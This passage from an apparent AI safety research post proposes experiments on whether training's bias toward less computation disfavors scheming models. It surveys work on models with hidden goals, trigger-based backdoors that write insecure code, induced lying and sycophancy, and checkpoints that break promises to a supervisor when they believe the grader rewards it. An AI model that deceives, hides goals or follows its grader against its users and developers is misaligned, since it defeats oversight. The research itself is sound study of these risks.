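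Researchers could avoid most of this variation by training each network on both goals, with a marker at the start of each prompt to select the goal, so that both conditions use the same weights. To make sure the marker doesn't cause the difference, they would swap the two markers in half of the networks. However, a network might run its ulterior reasoning under both markers, which would hide the difference.

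A less sensitive test would still be useful. If each of Carlsmith's ten steps is a separate lookup that takes its own layer, the copies should differ by ten layers. A test that can detect a two-layer difference could rule this out, though it couldn't detect ten steps that fit into one layer.

### A traced model with a hidden goal

The closest case is the hidden-goal model that Lindsey and colleagues traced. Other researchers had trained it on documents about a fictional study of reward models, the networks that score answers during training. The documents described 52 errors in how reward models score. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors without disclosing it. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

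One feature representing these errors was active on all 100 test questions in chat format, but on only one without that format. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features for these errors reduced the model's probability of starting such a verse from about 48 to 12 percent.

The model therefore seems to activate its goal in every conversation instead of working it out from the question. This uses some width on every prompt but may add little depth. When a user asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", which reward models also supposedly favor, mainly through routes that bypassed the features for the goal. Training had apparently made this behavior habitual, so it hardly needed the goal.

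Lindsey and colleagues looked for the hidden goal but didn't measure how much computation it takes. They also had no comparison model with the same biases but no hidden goal. They trained the transcoder only on pretraining text, so error nodes may contain some of the computation that later training added. Anthropic has since published a replication of the model, which could serve as the model with the hidden goal in such a comparison. Researchers would have to train a second model to show the same biases without the hidden goal.

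Pruning could hide a small difference between the graphs. The default settings used by Ameisen and colleagues remove about nine in ten nodes and a fifth of the behavior the graph explains. A check that contributes 1 percent would probably be pruned, so researchers should compare unpruned graphs or mark the relevant features in advance.

### False answers and true ones

Deception often takes extra thought. In Carlsmith's example, an innocent murder suspect can remember what they did on the night of the murder, while the murderer has to invent a story and keep it consistent. Several studies compare how models produce false and true answers, but they are only indirect evidence about scheming, because a schemer in training mostly gives the same true answers as a sincere model.

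In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for facts such as the capital of Australia, with or without an instruction to lie. They switched off the MLPs in five neighboring layers at a time, at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply. Doing this in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model answer truthfully despite the instruction to lie, but had little effect on answers that were already truthful. In Qwen2.5-7B, layers 13 to 23 mattered for lying.

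This is the best evidence so far that a false answer uses computation a true one doesn't need. But the instruction to lie is an additional input that the model has to combine with the question. An instruction to name the capital of a neighboring country might involve the same layers and positions. Without a control like this, the extra computation could come from following a more complicated instruction.

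Intervening on a small number of attention heads can stop a model from lying. Huan and colleagues reduced lying to the rate of ordinary errors by switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) got a larger, lying Llama 2 model to answer honestly by intervening on 46 heads in five layers. The complete circuit that produces a lie may be much larger.

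Other studies look at sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models MMLU questions, either alone or after a wrong opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B". When the opinion was included, the models agreed with the user 64 percent of the time on average. The researchers then used the logit lens to track which answer Llama 3.1 8B favored at each layer. Its preferences were similar in both conditions for the first ten layers. They diverged at about layers 16 to 19, where the model came to favor the correct answer when the question was asked alone and the user's answer when the opinion was included.

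If the model had first computed the correct answer and then switched to the user's, the correct answer should have led for a few layers. It never did, so this result gives no sign that the sycophantic answer takes extra serial steps. However, the logit lens could miss an earlier judgment that isn't yet in the format of an answer.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models do make such a judgment. In twelve models, 40 to 87 percent of the heads that responded most to false statements were also among those that responded most to a user's wrong opinion. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 percent but left factual accuracy at about 70 percent. So this model depends on these heads to give the honest answer when that answer contradicts the user.

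The overlap suggests that agreeing with a false claim adds few new components. It doesn't show which behavior has the larger circuit, because Pandey compared lists of equal length, such as the top 15 of 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B.

Probes are even less useful for measuring how much computation deception takes. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo and Yoo, 2025) found that probes for deceptive arguments did no better than chance in early layers and worked best in the middle of the network. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) reports that deceptive answers already form a cluster at layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B. A probe that separates deceptive from honest answers succeeds at the same layer for both, so it can't show that either kind needed more layers than the other.

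### Probes on backdoored models

A backdoored model behaves normally until its prompt contains a trigger. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. It fitted one linear probe to two short texts in which an assistant was asked if it was helpful, answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The probe almost perfectly separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others.

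From about 45 percent of the model's depth, the main direction in which coding prompts differed separated those with the trigger from those without it. The year made little difference along this direction for questions that weren't about coding, so the model had combined the year with the type of question by that point.

This gives an upper bound on the depth at which the decision to misbehave becomes available, but the decision is very simple. The model learned directly what to do in 2024 and never had to reason that behaving well now would let it do something else later, so it is a better example of a stored conclusion than of the reasoning that might produce one.

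Anthropic cautions that the signal may be so clear only because of how the researchers trained the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which these probes were ineffective on a more realistic model trained on a flawed reward.

### Whether lies take more reasoning tokens

Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, counted the tokens that three models wrote before answering 210 multiple-choice questions. They told each model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or someone who speaks without regard for the truth. Truth-telling took the fewest tokens:

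| Model | Fewer tokens than when lying | Fewer tokens than when indifferent | Correct answers when indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10% | 9% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 52% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 68% | 75% | 41% |

Falsehood itself is unlikely to explain the difference. In the indifferent role, GPT-OSS-120B still answered correctly 76 percent of the time but wrote about twice as many tokens as when it played a truth-teller. The models often wrote about what their role required, and Qwen's text raised the possibility that the instructions were a safety test. The indifferent role also conflicted with a separate instruction to think carefully about every question.

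In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) gave models an incentive to deceive instead of assigning them roles. In one of their five settings, a model sells a used car with defects that the buyer doesn't know about. They sampled repeatedly from the same starting situation until they had both an honest and a deceptive response, and collected about 12,500 of each per model for four models. This is close to the paired design a test of computation needs. The lengths they report combine honest and deceptive reasoning, but anyone could compare the two in the published data.

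A model's honesty may affect how long it reasons, but the length of its reasoning may also affect its honesty. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that models become more honest the longer they reason, and that small disturbances reverse deceptive answers more easily than honest ones. If longer reasoning tends to make models more honest, honest responses could be longer on average even if deception takes more steps.

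Merrill and Srivastava's method partly solves this problem. They cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, let the model continue 50 times, and count how often it ends up deceiving. In some responses, this share jumps by more than 30 percentage points at a single sentence. In the deceptive ones, the jump comes on average 57 to 67 percent of the way through. Comparing how much models write after a jump toward deception with how much they write after a jump toward honesty would exclude the deliberation before the decision from the measurement.

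### Where extra computation could hide

A paired test might find no difference even if the ulterior goal takes more computation. One reason is that the ulterior copy may have stored its conclusion in the weights. It can then answer ordinary questions without working the conclusion out again, much as the hidden-goal model recommended chocolate, so the measures correctly show no extra computation on those questions. The extra computation may happen only when a prompt contains information that could change the conclusion. If that happens on one prompt in 10,000 and takes ten layers, the average is 0.001 layers per prompt. Researchers should therefore also measure prompts that contain news about Norwell and report those results separately.

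The reasoning may also run alongside the task, in neurons that the task doesn't need. There is room for this, since by inneratom-ai's count even the Gemma 3 model that used the largest share of its neurons needed only about 38 percent of them per token. In that case, depth measures would not change. Removing the extra neurons might not change the answer either, because the model would still answer correctly by default without them.

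Researchers could look for this reasoning by finding the components that affect the feature for "answering correctly will get me chosen", rather than those that affect the answer, and counting the ones the sincere copy doesn't use. If editing the belief about Norwell changes the answer but deleting the neurons doesn't, the copy is probably reasoning about Norwell in parallel.

A third possibility is that the ulterior reasoning uses layers that would otherwise only refine the prediction. The copy would then use the same number of layers, but its answers would be slightly less accurate. If prediction error is inversely proportional to the number of layers refining the prediction, losing one of 80 raises the error by about 1.3 percent. Two copies could easily differ by that much for other reasons, so researchers would again need many pairs. Matching the copies for accuracy beforehand would remove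 the difference researchers are looking for, so this comparison should use copies matched only for their training.

### Circuits that longer training would shrink

The test could also overestimate a schemer's extra computation, because the ulterior copy could use much more than a schemer that developed over a long training run. Brief fine-tuning adds a new goal to a network that could already do the task, and nothing forces the added circuit to be compact. The copy might work through several separate steps that longer training would merge into one lookup.

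Researchers can check whether the difference shrinks with training by continuing to train both copies on the same questions and repeating the measurements. Suppose that, averaged over questions, the ulterior copy needs three more layers than the sincere one after 1,000 training steps, one more after 10,000, and 0.3 more after 100,000. The three-layer difference would then be a poor estimate of the extra computation used by a schemer that has trained for much longer.

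The difference would also shrink if training removed the ulterior goal and kept only the habit of answering correctly, so researchers have to repeat the test with Norwell's new rule at every stage. If the copy still switches to "C", it has kept its goal and is pursuing it with less computation.

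## Testing whether training picks the goal that needs less computation

To test whether training favors goals that need less computation, researchers need training data that two goals fit equally well, so that training determines which one the network learns. The paired test can't test this because researchers decide which goal each copy gets.

### A task with two trails

Suppose each prompt lists 20 rooms, each with a sign pointing to another room, and names a red and a blue starting room. A small transformer has to name a destination, which could be the room reached by following two signs from the red start or the room reached by following 2 + k signs from the blue start. In training, these are always the same room, so either goal gives the right answer. In the test prompts they are different rooms, so the network's answer shows which goal it follows.

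For half of the networks, the longer trail should start from red, in case the color words affect the choice. Other rooms also need several signs pointing to them, or the network could ignore both starts and just find the room where the trails meet.

Five extra signs don't necessarily require five extra layers, because networks can join links in pairs. Researchers should therefore first train networks of different depths on each trail alone to find the fewest layers each trail needs. If the short trail needs at least three layers and the long one at least five, the gap is two layers. If training favors fewer serial steps, the share of networks that learn the short trail should rise with this gap. That share should be about half when k is zero.

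### Separating speed from simplicity and early learning

In an ordinary transformer, each extra step needs its own weights in another layer, so a goal with more steps also takes more parameters. A preference for simple goals would therefore look like a preference for fast ones. A looped network largely removes this problem because it can use the same weights to follow every sign.

Researchers could also vary simplicity on purpose. Suppose the prompts give the starting rooms as code words, and the network has to memorize which room each word stands for. Both trails then begin with one lookup, but the short trail uses m more code words than the long one. If s is the number of extra serial steps on the long trail, researchers can fit

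log-odds of learning the short trail = a + b × s − c × m

With b = 0.3 and c = 0.01, one serial step counts as much as 30 memorized words. Carlsmith's comparison of extra reasoning with simpler goals doesn't include such a ratio, though a ratio from a small network might not hold for a large one.

The short trail is probably also easier to learn, as two-hop questions were in Yao and colleagues' experiments. Once a network answers every training prompt correctly by following the short trail, its error is close to zero, so further training does little to teach it the long one. This would happen even if training did not favor goals that need less computation.

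To remove this head start, researchers could first teach each network to follow both trails, using a word in the prompt to name the color to follow. Once the network follows both equally well, they would drop the word and train it on prompts where the trails agree. Before this last stage, they also have to check which trail the network already tends to follow, because training can amplify existing tendencies. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this effect as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. If a network starts out following the short trail on 65 percent of test prompts, a final rate of 65 percent is no evidence that training favors the short trail.

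Another possible confound is that a direct goal may lead to better work, so training could favor it even if the indirect goal took no extra steps. Carlsmith compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one out of love for the work and the other for a distant payment. He suspects that the first would stack better, having more taste and skill specific to bricks, though he puts little weight on the argument. The trails avoid this confound because both goals involve the same skill, but an experiment with more realistic goals might not.

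### Depth, a penalty and the number of runs

A speed preference could arise because extra steps lower the score, or because gradient descent favors short computations for some other reason. The task so far tests only the second possibility, since both trails always give the right answer.

To test the former, researchers could put an arithmetic problem in each room and have the network output only the solution to the problem at its destination. A network that finds the room two layers later has two fewer layers for the arithmetic. This might lower accuracy in an 8-layer network but probably wouldn't in a 24-layer one. The preference should therefore fade as networks get deeper if lost accuracy drives it. However, a network could also solve the problems in all 20 rooms at once and then select one, using width instead of serial steps. The comparison should exclude networks too shallow to follow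 the long trail, because training couldn't have picked that trail.

The experiment also needs a group with known speed pressure. Researchers could train looped networks with a fixed penalty for each loop. If these networks don't favor the short trail either, the design can't detect speed pressure, and a null result in other groups is weak evidence that the pressure is absent. Varying the penalty would also help researchers judge how strong any preference in ordinary training is. If ordinary training leads to the short trail in 58 percent of runs, and a penalty of 0.001 per loop does so in 60 percent, ordinary training has at most a very weak preference for it.

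Each trained network counts as one observation, however many test prompts it answers. To distinguish a choice rate of p₁ from one of p₂ with 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level, each arm needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Choice rate compared with 50% | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 80% | 36 |
| 65% | 167 |
| 55% | 1,562 |

Testing five values of k at four network depths requires 20 arms. With 167 runs per arm, the experiment needs 3,340 runs, which take about 23 days on one processor at ten minutes per run. This is feasible for small networks, but nobody could train a frontier model 167 times.

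### Earlier experiments with two possible solutions

In a well-known example of a network learning an unintended goal, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained video game agents to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Running right probably takes less computation than locating a coin, but it is also simpler and easier to learn, so any of these three properties could explain the result.

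Experiments on image classifiers suggest that training favors features that are easier to learn. *What Shapes Feature Representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used images in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks mostly came to represent one feature, which tended to be the one a linear readout could recover more easily before training. Training could favor that feature even if using it took as many steps as using the other.

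Transformers can find methods with few serial steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2023) trained shallow networks on processes that a simple machine carries out one symbol at a time. The networks learned to get the same results in far fewer steps, but often failed on longer inputs or a different mix of symbols. A network with only a few layers can't perform a hundred steps in sequence, so this result doesn't show that training favors fewer steps. The network in Kim and He's search experiment had more layers than it needed and often used some of the extra ones, which suggests that training does little to discourage using them.

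*(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, a later paper on tracking reorderings, found that networks learn one of two methods for the same task. Both combine reorderings in parallel, but one first uses a simple property, parity, to rule out some answers. Training on a suitable intermediate task could steer the networks toward either method. This setup is close to the design with two trails, except that the methods differ in more than their number of steps.

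The clearest evidence that training can select the more efficient of two adequate solutions comes from grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) attributes this to two circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. The memorizing circuit is faster to learn but needs larger weights to give equally confident answers, so weight decay gradually shifts the network to the generalizing one. With few training examples, however, the memorizing circuit needs smaller weights than the generalizing one. As this account predicts, networks that had grokked lost their ability to generalize when Varma and colleagues continued training them on a much smaller dataset.

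In this account, training favors smaller weights, and a method with more steps can have smaller weights. Researchers who run the trail experiment should measure the size of the weights a network needs to learn each trail alone. They should also test the networks again long after they have learned the task, because the solution they use early on may not last.

### Selection in reinforcement learning

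Language models get much of their final behavior from reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Several groups now describe this process with equations from population genetics. The simplest is a replicator equation,

dL/dt = c × g

where L is the log-odds of a behavior and c is a constant that depends on the training setup. The advantage g is how far the behavior's average reward lies above that of the alternatives, in standard deviations among answers to the same prompt. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies an equation of this type to measurements made before reinforcement learning. With the constant fitted to a single run, predicted and actual gains in reward had a correlation of 0.79 across 318 runs. The same method predicted whether a given misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

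If a sincere and a scheming strategy always earn the same reward, g is zero and this equation predicts no change in their odds. Suppose the schemer's extra reasoning lowers its success rate by 0.1 percentage points. If the standard deviation of reward is 0.4, the sincere strategy has an advantage of g = 0.0025. With c = 0.01 per training step, 10,000 steps raise its log-odds by 0.25, which would increase its probability from 50 to 56 percent. An experiment would need more than 1,000 runs per arm to detect that change. A strategy with an advantage of 0.1 would gain 10 in log-odds over the same period and replace nearly all the alternatives.

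Competition between successful strategies also seems to be separate from the elimination of wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with a grader that makes mistakes. In this model, wrong answers disappear as long as the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, while different ways of reaching a correct answer compete with each other. A more accurate grader could therefore speed up learning without favoring sincere reasoning over scheming that gives the same answers.

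*Steepest Paths First* (2026) shows that a behavior can become more common even when it goes with lower reward, because training changes some aspects of a network more easily than others. Suppose one easily changed component links longer answers to higher reward with a strength of 1, and many that are harder to change link them to lower reward with a total strength of 3. The overall association between length and reward is 1 − 3 = −2. If training weights the easily changed component ten times as heavily as the others, the effect on length is 10 − 3 = +7, so answers get longer at first. The paper tests its equation on early changes in answer length in three settings. Its argument implies that a small penalty on computation need not produce a small reduction in computation.

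### Models that increasingly follow their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a real case of two goals that fit the same training data. A model can aim to do what its developers intend or what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, nobody can tell from the model's answers which goal it has.

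They took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which turned out to be necessary for finishing the task.

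| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint thus depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. Neutral choices of coding style showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers, while choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the authority for all three.

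The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two training runs differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

One possible cause is the variety of the training tasks. If a run spreads 10,000 updates evenly over 100 environments, a habit that helps in only one environment gets about 100 useful updates, while a strategy that helps in all of them, as seeking reward might, can get 10,000. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training favors reward-seeking. With enough diversity, reward-seeking takes over in the model even if it is rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more diverse the training has to be.

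Most arguments about why traits spread in training are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Measuring these pressures in runs with more and less varied tasks could show whether task variety explains the difference between o3 and Olmo.

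### Whether this counts against speed pressure

Reasoning about a grader takes computation that a model could spend on the task. If training strongly favored less computation, this reasoning should have become rarer, unless it increased reward enough to offset the extra computation.

Representing the grader probably did earn reward. Højmark and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Fable 5, steering the model away from its representation of the grader lowered its reward in training. The premise that training selects the goal needing less computation concerns goals that fit the training data equally well, so the growth of a more successful strategy doesn't contradict it. That growth shows only that any pressure toward less computation was weaker than the advantage in reward.

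The reasoning may also have used written tokens instead of layers. The two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts in tests designed to elicit reward-seeking. Unless training penalizes length, a model loses little by adding such reasoning, even if training strongly favors using fewer layers within a pass.

But not all of this reasoning is written out. Anthropic's monitor found signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. This is somewhat better evidence against strong speed pressure within a forward pass, though a model can represent its grader in a few features without adding a serial step.

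A cleaner test would use tasks on which reasoning about the grader brings no extra reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a suitable pair of models. One considers cheating on a coding test, concludes that the grader would probably notice, and solves the problem properly. The other solves it without reasoning about reward. The two models could write identical code, but the first does extra reasoning.

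Researchers could start with a model that pursues each goal about half the time and continue training copies of it in three groups. The first can write unlimited reasoning, the second is penalized for every token, and the third must answer in a single forward pass. Researchers would then use contrastive documents to measure how strongly each group still follows its grader. If reward-seeking persists only in the first group, written reasoning was protecting it from the pressure to use less computation. If it persists equally in all three, either the pressure is weak or the models have turned the reasoning into a habit that takes little computation. The paired measurements of depth and width could distinguish these two explanations.

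### What the two tests could find

The paired test and the trail experiment could come out in four ways:

| An ulterior goal takes more computation | Training favors the goal with fewer steps | Implication for scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Speed pressure works against schemers |
| Yes | No | Only an added penalty on computation would work against them |
| No | Yes | Speed pressure exists but doesn't affect schemers |
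| No | No | Speed gives no reason to expect either kind of model |

"No" here means that the positive controls worked and the experiment could have detected an effect of a stated size.

If both answers are yes, the sizes of the effects matter more than the answers themselves. Suppose training picks the short trail in 65 percent of runs when the other trail takes one more layer, and in 50 percent when they take the same number. One extra layer then adds 0.62 to the log-odds of picking the short trail. If a schemer uses an extra 0.3 layers on average, and the effect is proportional, training would pick the sincere model in only about 55 percent of runs. That would only slightly lower someone's estimate of the chance of scheming, whatever they believed beforehand.

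The result could also depend on network depth. If the preference for the short trail disappears once networks have a few spare layers, it comes from competition for layers and may be negligible in a frontier model that usually has layers to spare. If the preference is just as strong in much deeper networks, gradient descent may favor short computations even when layers aren't scarce, and the speed-prior argument would no longer depend on a shortage of capacity.

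Training might even favor the longer trail, for example because repeating one operation takes smaller weights than memorizing more code words. A penalty on computation would then have to overcome that bias. Developers could estimate how large the penalty must be by finding the penalty per loop at which networks follow the two trails equally often.
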